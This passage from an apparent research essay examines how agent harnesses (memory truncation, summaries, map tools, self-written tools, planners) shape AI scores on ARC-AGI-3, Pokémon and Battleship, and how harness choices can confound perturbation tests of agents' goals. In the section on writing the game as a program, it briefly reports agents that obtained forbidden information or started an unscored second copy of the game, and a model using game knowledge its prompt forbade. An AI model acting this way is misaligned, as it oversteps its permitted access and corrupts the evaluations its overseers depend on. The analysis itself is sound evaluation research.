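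Summaries with notes did better, but success varied with how the model had learned the fact. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 92% of the episodes in which it had derived the fact from clues, but in only 43% of those in which it had seen the fact. The summary or notes still held the fact in 92% and 38.5% of cases respectively. Lencevicius labels this comparison exploratory and does not explain it. Perhaps a model is more likely to record a conclusion it worked out than a detail it read in passing. Agents are usually told about a rule change in a single announcement, so if this explanation is right, a summary is more likely to lose the change than if the agent had worked it out.

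Other studies that Lencevicius cites suggest the effect of lost context varies a good deal with the task. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Mehta and Datta found that dropping old turns reduced success from 56.7% to 22.0%, and preserving the agent's plan did not close the gap. But for coding agents, Fan and colleagues found that making removed material recoverable did not improve accuracy.

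### Which part of memory closes the gap

ARC Prize runs its games in two harnesses. The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses the conversation format and memory settings that a developer built for its own model, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. Models often score far higher with the Provider Adapter, but the two harnesses differ in several ways at once.

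Lencevicius changed these features one at a time for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first harness, Standard, had truncation and the note-taking instruction. The second replaced truncation with summaries, the third removed the instruction, and the fourth, the Provider Adapter, added retained reasoning. Gemini played four games with each harness, and one run counted for each combination of game and harness.

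| Memory policy | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation and notes (Standard) | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Summaries and notes | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Summaries only | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Summaries and retained reasoning (Provider Adapter) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

The gap between the two official harnesses is about 63 points. Summaries with notes recovered 86% of it without retaining any private reasoning. Summaries alone recovered 43%, and adding retained reasoning supplied the other 57%. These shares depend on the order in which the features are added. Notes and retained reasoning may partly overlap, since both can preserve what the model has worked out. Lencevicius did not run a harness with both, which would have tested this.

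The evidence for the exact shares is weak. In FT09, an earlier run with summaries alone cleared five of six levels and scored 71.43. It ended because the model used up its output-token limit on private reasoning and returned an empty summary. Lencevicius raised the limit after seeing this and ran the game again, and the new run scored 18.06. If the earlier run counted instead, summaries alone would recover 65% of the gap and retained reasoning would account for the other 35%. Two runs of FT09 in the Standard harness scored 58.17 and 18.11, so a single run is weak evidence about a particular combination.

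Lencevicius selected the four games partly because their published scores already showed a large gap, so the results describe games in which the Provider Adapter was known to help. Model calls were much slower in the Standard harness, and two of its four runs hit a 12-hour limit. Scoring every run on its first 150 actions still left a gap of about 54 points, so slow calls probably do not explain most of the gap. The ranking of summaries with notes above truncation with notes looks fairly safe, since it held in all four games, but how much credit belongs to notes and how much to retained reasoning is less certain.

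The probe with lookups cannot settle that division. Lencevicius planned to test retained reasoning with it on another OpenAI model, but stopped because the model hardly reasoned at the steps that showed the clues, so there was nothing useful to retain.

Memory also appears to matter more late in a game. In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 25 games, the Standard harness cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached (levels 1 and 2) and 15 of the 26 late ones (level 4 onwards). The Provider Adapter cleared 47 of 50 early levels and 63 of 75 late ones. After allowing for differences between games, Lencevicius estimates the Provider Adapter's advantage at 14 percentage points on early levels and 44 on late ones.

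That pattern is consistent with agents losing rules they had learned earlier, but it is not strong evidence of it. Levels come in order, so each run can fail at most one, and the rates mostly reflect where the runs stopped. Early clear rates were also close to the maximum, which left little room for an advantage to show. On a scale that corrects for this, Lencevicius could not distinguish the difference from zero.

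### Two settings at OpenAI

OpenAI had run into the same problem with its own model a few months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, even though it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. Records of its play show that the model thought for a long time about each action and made little progress.

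The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. Truncation also removed older moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

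OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it advises developers to use the interface that provides both. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, though, because ARC Prize later found a larger gap with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, which sets how much it reasons before replying.

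| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a difference of about 3 points with the Provider Adapter and 45 points with the Standard harness. More thinking seems to partly compensate for poor memory, but even at maximum effort the Standard harness stayed far behind the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort. The runs at maximum effort also cost less with the Provider Adapter, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

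In the bottom two rows of the Standard column, the model oddly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this. Without private reasoning, the model may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may think in private, and the harness then discards that thinking. Comparing the lengths and contents of the visible replies at the two settings would be an easy check.

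The gap persisted in the next version. ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with a provider adapter but scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%, although its score in *Results*, 97.72%, is lower than GPT-6.2's. So the choice of harness can change which model ranks higher.

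Comparisons of published scores can easily overlook the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol's.

### An old habit that looks like an old goal

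These experiments matter for perturbation tests because such a test often depends on a single piece of evidence, the announcement or event that reveals the change. An agent that has lost that evidence can appear to be still pursuing an old goal. None of the experiments changed a rule partway through a game or measured goals.

The lever game gives an idea of the size of the problem. In that invented example, an agent that wants the exit seeks the key with probability 0.1 if it still has the announcement and 0.85 if it does not. Let $m$ be the probability that its memory still holds the announcement. Then

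$$P(\text{seeks key}\mid\text{wants exit})=0.1\,m+0.85\,(1-m).$$

An agent that wants the key seeks it with probability 0.9 whatever it remembers. Suppose that $m$ is 0.215, the rate at which GPT-6 Luna's notes held the fact in the truncated window. Observing that the agent seeks the key then favours "wants the key" by only 1.3 to 1. At 0.385, the rate for summaries with notes when the model had only seen the fact, the ratio is 1.6 to 1. At 0.92, the rate when it had derived the fact, the ratio is 5.6 to 1, and with perfect memory it is 9 to 1. The rates come from one model on an artificial task, so they can't be applied directly to another game. Still, they show that knowing only that the agent had notes or summaries is not nearly enough to interpret the result.

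In many games the agent can test the rule by trying the key in the door. Its first trip to the key is then weak evidence of its goal, and its behaviour after the key fails is better evidence. A harness that shows the agent only a short window of recent steps can spoil this evidence too. Once the failed attempt has dropped out of the window, a sensible agent may fetch the key and try again, and keep doing so for the rest of the game, which looks like stubborn attachment to the key. The timing of these returns should help to distinguish forgetting from attachment. Returns that occur only after the last failure has left the window suggest forgetting, while returns with the failure still in view need another explanation.

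Truncation can preserve an old habit even though it removes the oldest turns first, and so loses the evidence for the old rule before the evidence for the new one. The habit can have sources other than those turns, such as an association between keys and doors that the model brings from its training. A note can also remain after the evidence for it is gone. A model that has copied "the key opens the door" from turn to turn may keep copying it after the announcement has disappeared. Summaries carry the same risk if they record the old rule, which the agent has used many times, and omit a change that it saw once.

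Keeping the full history avoids this kind of loss, but it may also influence the results, because the context contains both the announcement and every earlier turn in which the agent followed the old rule. In the experiment on inherited goals, two models continued to pursue profit after the system prompt changed, with their own earlier actions still in context. A long record of past behaviour may therefore strengthen a habit even when the agent has all the information it needs to change course.

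Models may also respond differently to the same gap in memory. When the fact was no longer in memory, GPT-6 Luna guessed and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose nothing. In a perturbation test, an observer might mistake some of the guesses for preferences and the failure to choose for incompetence, although both models lacked the same information. A game that requires a move every turn would make this worse, because an agent that would otherwise choose nothing has to make a move.

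The previous section's remedy was to save the exact text the model received and check it for the announcement. This works well in a harness with visible notes. GPT-6 Astra's notes were terse but readable, for example "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and an experimenter could search notes like these for the lever. The harness with the Provider Adapter gives the agent the best memory, but it also makes that memory the hardest to check, because the retained reasoning arrives in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.

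A sudden rise in reasoning when the agent makes a choice might mean that it is missing information, though a hard decision could have the same effect. In the condition where the fact could not be seen again, GPT-6 Luna used 3.7 to 4.3 times as many reasoning tokens in the harnesses that could lose the fact as with full history.

A better check is Lencevicius's control, which repeats the fact at the moment the agent needs it. If an agent that had been going for the key now pulls the lever, it probably went for the key because it had lost that information. If it still goes for the key, forgetting is no longer a good explanation, although the agent may have misunderstood the rule. In a test of goals, the reminder also draws attention to the lever, and an agent might take it as a hint about what to do. The experimenter can reduce this risk by repeating a neutral description of both objects in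 every condition, including the unchanged game.

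## Map tools and game state supplied by the harness

A harness can also supply a map tool, which records walls, doors and other features as the agent explores and shows the model this record on every turn. The model then doesn't need to remember the layout, and it may not even have noticed a recorded wall when it first walked past.

Pokémon is the best-documented case. The early games take place on a grid, and the Game Boy's screen shows an area 10 squares wide and 9 high, so a player in a forest of 40 by 40 squares sees less than 6% of it at a time. A map tool usually starts by reading the character's coordinates from the memory of the emulator, the program that imitates the console. It also reads which squares on screen block movement and records them at the right coordinates in a stored grid, which fills in as the character walks. Each turn, the harness prints the grid as text or draws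 it over the screenshot, often with labels for doors, people and signs. Some harnesses also search the grid for a route.

Once the character has explored the whole forest, the model has all 1,600 squares in its context on every turn. This makes a partly hidden game almost fully visible, though anything the tool doesn't record, such as the next opponent's team, stays hidden.

The map can also be wrong. A live map updates every square from the current game state each turn, while a stale map repeats earlier readings that may be out of date. Many map tools are live for the squares on screen and stale for the rest. A tool that loads its walls from a file prepared from the original game is stale everywhere once an experimenter edits the game.

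### Pokémon Red in 2025

In 2025, models could hardly play without map tools and game state from the harness. The anonymous *Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red in nearly the same harness, built on code by David Hershey of Anthropic. All three models saw the screen badly. In the opening bedroom, they usually mistook the bed or a plant for the staircase, walked straight to it, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions. The author added one aid after another.

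| Aid | What changed |
|---|---|
| Grid coordinates on the screenshot | Claude could use the navigation tool more sensibly, because it now knew which square was which |
| Labels that the model stores at coordinates | A small gain, for example in finding a Pokémon Center again, but a wrong label could mislead the model for hundreds of actions |
| Marks on squares already visited | Little effect, until the prompt recommended a "depth-first search" in mazes and Claude made a credible attempt at one |
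| Red for blocked squares, cyan for open ones | Fewer attempts to walk through furniture, though the models still took open ground for buildings |
| A text map drawn by the model | Probably harmful, even when the model worked from the game's own collision data (the record of which squares block movement) |
| A text tag naming the current location | Models stopped inventing locations, but only after a stern warning that the tag came from the game's memory |
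| A critic, a second model call that gives hints | Helped the model out of some loops, but sometimes repeated its false beliefs |

These are one person's impressions of several aids combined, with no matched runs. They suggest that supplying information was not enough, since the models often ignored an aid until the system prompt included instructions for using it. The effect of a map therefore also depends on the prompt.

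The two best-known attempts of the time were public streams, Claude Plays Pokémon and Gemini Plays Pokémon. Gemini got much further, but *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post from April 2025, argues that the two runs could not be compared directly. Gemini had a text map and more detailed labels. Its pathfinder could plan a route across a whole explored area, while Claude's navigation tool reached only squares on the screen. Joel Zhang, who developed Gemini's harness, also modified it during the run as difficulties arose. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model took 813 hours to finish Pokémon Blue and calls this a development run. Asked why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude, Zhang replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." *Research Notes* describes using both models in the same harness and finds no convincing evidence that Gemini was meaningfully better.

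### Perception and memory tested separately

*lmgame-Bench* offers better-controlled evidence from simpler games. Thirteen models played six games, and the ten that accept images played both with and without the harness. Scores were significantly higher with the harness in every game except Super Mario Bros., according to paired t-tests, which compare each model with itself. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

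For two of the games, Sokoban and 2048, the experimenters also switched on each module separately. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge them. The perception module reads the board from the game's own data and lists it as text, such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module supplies recent turns and written lessons from earlier mistakes. The table gives average scores over three runs.

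| Model | Sokoban, no module | Sokoban, perception | Sokoban, memory | 2048, no module | 2048, perception | 2048, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 97.6 | 117.0 | 115.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 120.5 | 117.4 | 118.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 114.2 | 115.3 | 107.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 73.7 | 98.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 66.3 | 102.5 |
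| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 73.3 | 107.0 |

In Sokoban, the perception module helped o4-mini and Gemini a great deal, while memory hardly helped. The whole board is already on screen, so the module only translated the picture into coordinates, which was apparently what those two models had been missing. The three weakest models scored zero even with a perfect description of the board, so reading the image was not their only problem.

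In 2048, memory helped the weakest models most, but it only raised them to roughly the level of random play, which scores 100.4. Without help, they scored far below that. Memory may have stopped them from repeating moves that no longer changed anything, though the scores alone don't show whether it did. Part of the improvement also came from o3, which wrote the lessons in the memory module.

The two modules together raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Candy Crush score from 126 to 484, compared with about 117 for random play. A related paper on a general modular harness tested the modules separately and found that memory helped in both Candy Crush and 2048.

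### One game, several harnesses

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) set up a standard test on Pokémon Emerald, from the start of the game to the first gym leader. Five models completed this route using the paper's own harness, which included a pathfinder and specialized sub-agents for battles and puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes. Without a harness, frontier models completed effectively 0% of the route. General-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code also did badly, even with the same models, because the agents made false assumptions about their progress.

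*Continual Harness* by Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a second paper from an overlapping team, uses a "minimalist" harness as its baseline. At every step, this harness uses the emulator's memory to give the model a text map of the visible squares and a small margin around them. It has no sub-agents, stored memory or ready-made navigation skills. With this harness, Gemini 3 Pro reached a median of 98% of the 31 milestones on a longer Emerald route that ends at the third gym.

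The gap between this 98% and the 0% for models without a harness doesn't show how much the map contributed, because the models and the length of the runs also differed. "Minimal" is a poor description of what a model sees in this harness, which includes a live map.

Karten, Zhang and colleagues also let the model build its own harness, starting from the minimal one. At regular intervals, a second call has the same model review recent play for signs of failure, such as walking in loops, and rewrite the system prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory without restarting the game. With the Pro model, this raised completion from 98% to 100% and reduced the median cost from $215 to $130. The navigation skills it wrote at first produced routes almost 50% longer than the shortest path, but the routes soon came within 10% of it.

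The small Flash-Lite model reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal harness but only 3% to 13% when it tried to improve the harness. The same freedom to build tools helped another model, so the direction of the effect depended on the model.

*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis from the same project as *Continual Harness*, compares five harness configurations with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24-hour runs. Harnesses that the model had built were at least as efficient as the expert-designed one up to about 80% completion. Starting with a harness from an earlier run sped up early progress by as much as 20%, but that harness did worse in the harder parts of the game when frozen. Because the thesis and *Continual Harness* share a team, a game and a method, they hardly count as independent confirmation of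 each other.

Karten, Zhang and colleagues found that, with the same harness, Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in Pokémon Crystal in about half the turns that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed. The biggest difference came in a lighthouse where the way forward leads through a pit. Gemini 3 Pro first avoided the pits as dangerous, then ran out of safer ideas and stepped into one. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept repeating bad assumptions and spent 16,403 turns before it obtained the badge. An observer who saw only the avoidance might have inferred that both agents cared about staying out of pits, when they held a false belief about them.

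### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots without maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with helper tools.

Anthropic did not publish the harness or the number of steps for its vision-only Pokémon run, so Qingze Hu built a similar harness and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu also examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that gives the model just screenshots. Some that supposedly rely on the screen alone also add coordinates from the emulator's memory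 to the prompt.

The strongest models clearly need fewer aids than those of 2025, at least in this game. But Fable 5 also had remembered knowledge of Pokémon, which the system prompt forbade it to rely on. It wrote in its notes that it had to collect "Oak's Parcel", 141 turns before the game first mentioned the item. Its notes also used the English names, although Hu's screen text was in Chinese.

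To test how much this knowledge helped, Hu ran the same model and harness on *The Brave Wanderer*, a fan-made game released in January 2026, for which the model was unlikely to have seen a guide. Hu estimates that 2,000 turns covered about 1% of the game's main story, compared with about 10% of FireRed's. The model wrote that it was "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed. It walked past a building that looked like a Pokémon Center, but when a quest sent it to the Pokémon Center hours later, it didn't know where to go and was still guessing when the run ended.

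Familiarity is not the only difference between the two games. Hu points out that the fan-made game also has a much harder opening maze, and each game was run only once. Still, a map tool would probably have prevented a mistake like the lost building. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) had four recent models play Pokémon Blue, and their results varied widely. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames, about four times the human record, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. Moonshot's Kimi K3 never reached it.

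### When the coin or the wall moves

All these results concern success, but in a test of goals it matters most whether the map shows the change. Suppose an agent knows a level in which a coin (`C`) lies at the end of a corridor, with an empty side passage halfway along. The agent starts at `@`, and `#` marks a wall.

```
#############
#@.........C#
######.######
     #.#
     #.#
     #.#
     #.#
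     #.#
     ###
```

The experimenter moves the coin to the bottom of the side passage, six squares below the corridor. A Game Boy screen shows only about four squares below the character, so the agent can't see the coin as it walks past the opening.

A live map of the whole level shows the coin (`C`) in its new place on the first turn. An agent pursuing the coin turns down the passage, while one heading for the end of the corridor keeps going, so the test distinguishes the two goals as intended.

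A stale map still shows the `C` at the end of the corridor. Both agents walk past the opening, so this behaviour is no evidence of which goal an agent has. An observer who knew only that the coin had moved would see the same result as in CoinRun, and might conclude that the model had learned to go right.

A map that is up to date but has no symbol for coins causes a similar problem. An agent that wants the coin has no reason to prefer the side passage and may well look first where the coin has always been. This could easily happen in practice, because the state information in *The PokeAgent Challenge* leaves out items, moving obstacles and the state of puzzles, which an experimenter would be likely to change. The agent can still find them in the screenshot, but only if they are on screen and it recognizes them.

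Whether the map is live or stale also matters when the walls change. Suppose the coin stays at the end of the corridor, but the experimenter blocks the corridor just beyond the opening and extends the side passage to lead around the obstacle. An agent with a live map can turn into the side passage on its first attempt, while one with a stale map walks into the new wall and may keep trying if the map still shows open floor there. This can look like attachment to the old route or incompetence, even though the agent is following the map it has.

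An agent that reaches the end of the corridor and sees no coin may not notice the conflict. A person would probably start to search and find the goal, but the models of 2025 often didn't. In *Research Notes*, o3 made a small error about the position of some items in a laboratory and then spent hundreds of actions looking for them in the wrong place, although the screen showed that they weren't there. Gemini also followed mistakes in its history or map when the screen contradicted them. Hu had a more extreme case with a small local model, which wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and acted on this for more than 1,800 turns. Hu's later system prompt therefore told the model to treat its notes as guesses. So an agent can persist at the old location because it relies on text over what it sees, and a prompt can change how much it relies on that text.

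A live map has a drawback too. If the coin is the only object with a symbol, the agent may go for it because the symbol makes it seem important. To test for this, the experimenter can give a few worthless objects symbols as well and see whether the agent goes for those too. As with the lever announcement, it helps to save the prompt, and here the experimenter can check it against the emulator's memory.

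A model that knows FireRed from its training can still rely on an outdated layout after the map tool is removed. Hu proposes shuffling the game's geography while leaving its graphics unchanged, so that the model's knowledge of the game becomes misleading. If a town has moved south and the agent still goes north, it may be relying on the old layout. The experimenter could test this by repeating the run with a live map that shows the town in the south, much like repeating the lever announcement at the moment of choice. An agent that still goes north may be disregarding the map or pursuing another goal in that direction.

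## Planning code and tools that do part of the work

Even with a perfect live map, the model must work out its own route. Other harnesses do some of that work too. Those that do the least provide a code sandbox, where the model can write and run programs at any time. Some require the model to turn its understanding of the game into a simulator and plan inside it. In others, the developers' own planner selects the moves, and the harness seldom calls the model.

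### Two games and the Duke harness

ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public ARC-AGI-3 games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. Results varied widely between games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness in a variant of the game TR87, but 0.0% both ways in BP35. The Duke harness appears to be a code sandbox, since Faisal likens it to a later harness, the Duck, in which the model plays by writing and running Python in a live session.

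*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from these scores that a harness's gains on games its builders had seen do not carry over to unseen games. The example supports this poorly, because TR87 is not one of the three games the builders targeted, so in that case the gain apparently did carry over. *ARC-AGI-3* also concludes that perception does not limit frontier models in these games. But a model that can run code can have a program read the grid, so a high score in a sandbox does not show that the model could read the grid unaided.

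Later work on TR87 makes this a real concern. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on all 25 public games, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game. The tests used general coding harnesses (Claude Code for Claude, Codex for GPT) and three versions of VISTA, a harness that shows the model images of the game. The first version had no notes, the second let the model keep notes, and the third also let it write its own tools and instructions as it played.

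| Model | Harness | TR87 | BP35 | Mean of 25 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 71.4 | 0.8 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VISTA without notes | 0.6 | 5.4 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VISTA with notes | 71.4 | 5.3 | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VISTA with notes and self-written tools | 100 | 8.8 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 0.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | VISTA without notes | 11.8 | 2.4 | 21.1 |
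| GPT-5.6 Terra | VISTA with notes | 1.5 | 1.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | VISTA with notes and self-written tools | 100 | 6.6 | 38.2 |

TR87 involves matching small symbols. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra took the symbols to be 7 by 7 cells when they were 5 by 5. It could not compare them reliably, so it spent 1,320 actions trying combinations on level 2 and never solved it. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program that extracted each symbol from the pixels and compared symbols under every rotation and reflection. It then solved level 2 in 32 actions and the whole game in 256. The model had misread the screen in the first run, but an observer might have concluded that it could not plan, or even that it liked turning the wheels.

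Self-written tools can also do the planning. In LP85, a puzzle about rotating rings of tiles, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a search program and finished the last level in 20 actions, compared with 133 with only notes and 159 for the human baseline. In LS20, it wrote a planner that calculated how to meet a moving object. The two models ran their own tools an average of 132 and 197 times per game, so they did much of their thinking in code.

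The version with self-written tools scored lower than the version with notes alone in 6 of the 25 games for Claude and 8 for GPT. These appear to be single runs, so the small drops may be noise. In BP35, tools still made little difference, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 on that game in a different harness, which had the model write and test a simulator.

ARC Prize also showed that a harness can score well without any model ability. It released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. This resembles the Brute, the algorithm that memorized button presses in Atari games. Moving a single important object would probably make the replay program fail, so a perturbation test would easily detect it. It is harder to tell whether the model has any ability when the agent has a planner, because the planner can adapt to the change without the model doing anything.

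### Writing the game as a program

Schema, a harness from July 2026, reportedly has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. It reportedly scores about 99% on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tested a closely related method under controlled conditions and obtained almost the same score.

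In the fullest version of that experiment, a coding agent has to write four connected programs. One applies the game's rules to a state, another reconstructs the starting state of a level, a third draws the state as a 64-by-64 grid, and the fourth, a planner, searches for a sequence of moves that completes the level. The agent has instructions to run a verifier after each change to the code. The verifier replays every recorded attempt in the simulator. It checks the status at each step and compares every cell of the predicted screen with the recording until the attempt ends. A second verifier checks that the planner's solution to each completed level also wins in the simulator.

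A simulator is valuable in ARC-AGI-3, where the score depends on the number of moves, because the agent can try thousands of moves in it without having them counted. Passing the verifier shows only that the program matches everything that has happened so far, so it may still be wrong about a door that the agent has never tried.

The experiment compared this version with three simpler ones. The simplest required only a written description of the rules, although the agent could still run Python. The second also required a simulator, in any form. The third added prompts to simplify the simulator by replacing special cases with general rules. The full version added the fixed set of programs and the verifiers. Each entry below is the mean score over the 25 public games, with one run per game.

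| Model and reasoning effort | Description | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not run | not run | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | not run | not run | 98.8 |

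The version with verifiers came first every time, though sometimes by a small margin. Requiring a simulator without verifiers made GPT-5.5 perform worse, perhaps because maintaining the simulator took effort away from the game. A better model or more reasoning usually mattered more than the choice of version. The rows for GPT-5.6 Sol come from a later release of the harness, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Sol was also released after the public games, so its training data may have included them.

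Verification used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the written description. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites research in which an agent kept its history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant parts. Schema and another specialized harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as that agent for similar scores. So a harness can apparently reach top scores on the public set without a costly modelling routine, at least with the strongest models.

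In a perturbation test, the experimenter can read the simulator, which is a major advantage over a model's private reasoning. In the game where a lever replaces a key, the experimenter could check whether the key still opens the door in the program. The planner also needs a condition to search for, such as reaching the exit. ARC-AGI-3 does not state the objective, so the model has to guess this condition, and the code contains its current guess.

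However, the written program may not explain a particular move. In this experiment, the agent could ignore its simulator, and the controlling software did not check how the code contributed to each action. An experimenter would need to log the planner's output and compare it with the agent's move.

The verifier could also delay the agent's response to a rule change. Suppose that halfway through a game, unannounced, the lever starts opening the door instead of the key. Every recorded attempt shows the key working, so the old simulator passes every check and the planner keeps sending the agent to the key. Once the key fails, the verifier reports a mismatch. The agent then needs a program that reproduces both the old successes and the new failure, so the program must include a rule that changes partway through the game. If the agent assumes that rules are permanent, it may look for some other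 difference between the successes and the failure and keep experimenting with the key. That persistence would come from an assumption about the game, so it would be poor evidence that the agent values keys.

A sandbox also lets the agent do things the experimenter did not intend. In early versions of the harness, one agent obtained information it should not have had, and another apparently started a second copy of the game to use as an unscored simulator. Later versions hid the game's identity, blocked web search and rejected second copies. In a perturbation test, a second copy could ruin the result in either direction. A copy of the edited game would reveal the change before the agent met it in scored play, and a copy of the original would accurately simulate rules that no longer applied.

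### A planner that plays Battleship

In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built an agent that could play Collaborative Battleship without a language model. In this game, the player looks for hidden ships by firing at squares and asking questions about their locations. Each board had 64 squares, 14 of them occupied. The player had 40 shots and 15 questions, and the observations had an error rate of 0.1.

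The harness had four parts, which were added one at a time. The first tracked the agent's beliefs as 500 possible arrangements of the ships, updated after each observation. With only this part, the agent fired at the square most likely to contain a ship and asked no questions. The second part was a planner that simulated possible shots and questions and ranked them by how much each was expected to narrow down the arrangements. The third monitored the agent's prediction errors and could adjust its strategy by fixed rules. The fourth was a small language model that could write these adjustments when confidence was low.

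They played 18 boards three times each, for 54 games per version.

| Harness | Turns with a model call | Games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | 0% | 27 | 50.0% |
| Beliefs and planning | 0% | 40 | 74.1% |
| Rule-based adjustments installed but switched off | 0% | 31 | 57.4% |
| Rule-based adjustments switched on | 0% | 30 | 55.6% |
| Adjustments by the model | 4.3% | 29 | 53.7% |

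Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points without any model calls. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two versions overlap slightly (the lower one ends at 62.9% and the upper one starts at 61.1%), although Jung and Son describe them as non-overlapping. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance. A simple test of 40 wins against 27 would give a p-value of about 0.01 if the games were independent, but each board was played three times, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

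The fall from 74.1% to 57.4% is harder to interpret, because adding the third part also changed the rules for asking questions. The agent asked roughly 8 questions per game instead of 12. The model's contribution was very small. When it wrote the adjustments, the agent won one fewer game than with the fixed rules, and its shots were slightly more accurate.

This does not mean that language models contribute little to game agents in general, because Battleship suits a search program unusually well and the model that wrote the adjustments was small enough to run locally. When Jung and Son let other models choose every action without the planner, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini won 77.8% of games, GPT-5-nano 29.6%, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout none. GPT-5-mini won about as often as the planner, so an observer could not tell from the win rate alone which of them was playing.

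### An objective written by the developers

The two simplest Battleship agents also appear to have different motives, though neither uses a language model. One fires wherever a hit looks most likely, and an observer might call it impatient. The other has a scoring rule in its planner that leads it to ask a dozen questions per game and choose shots that will give it new information, which an observer might take for curiosity.

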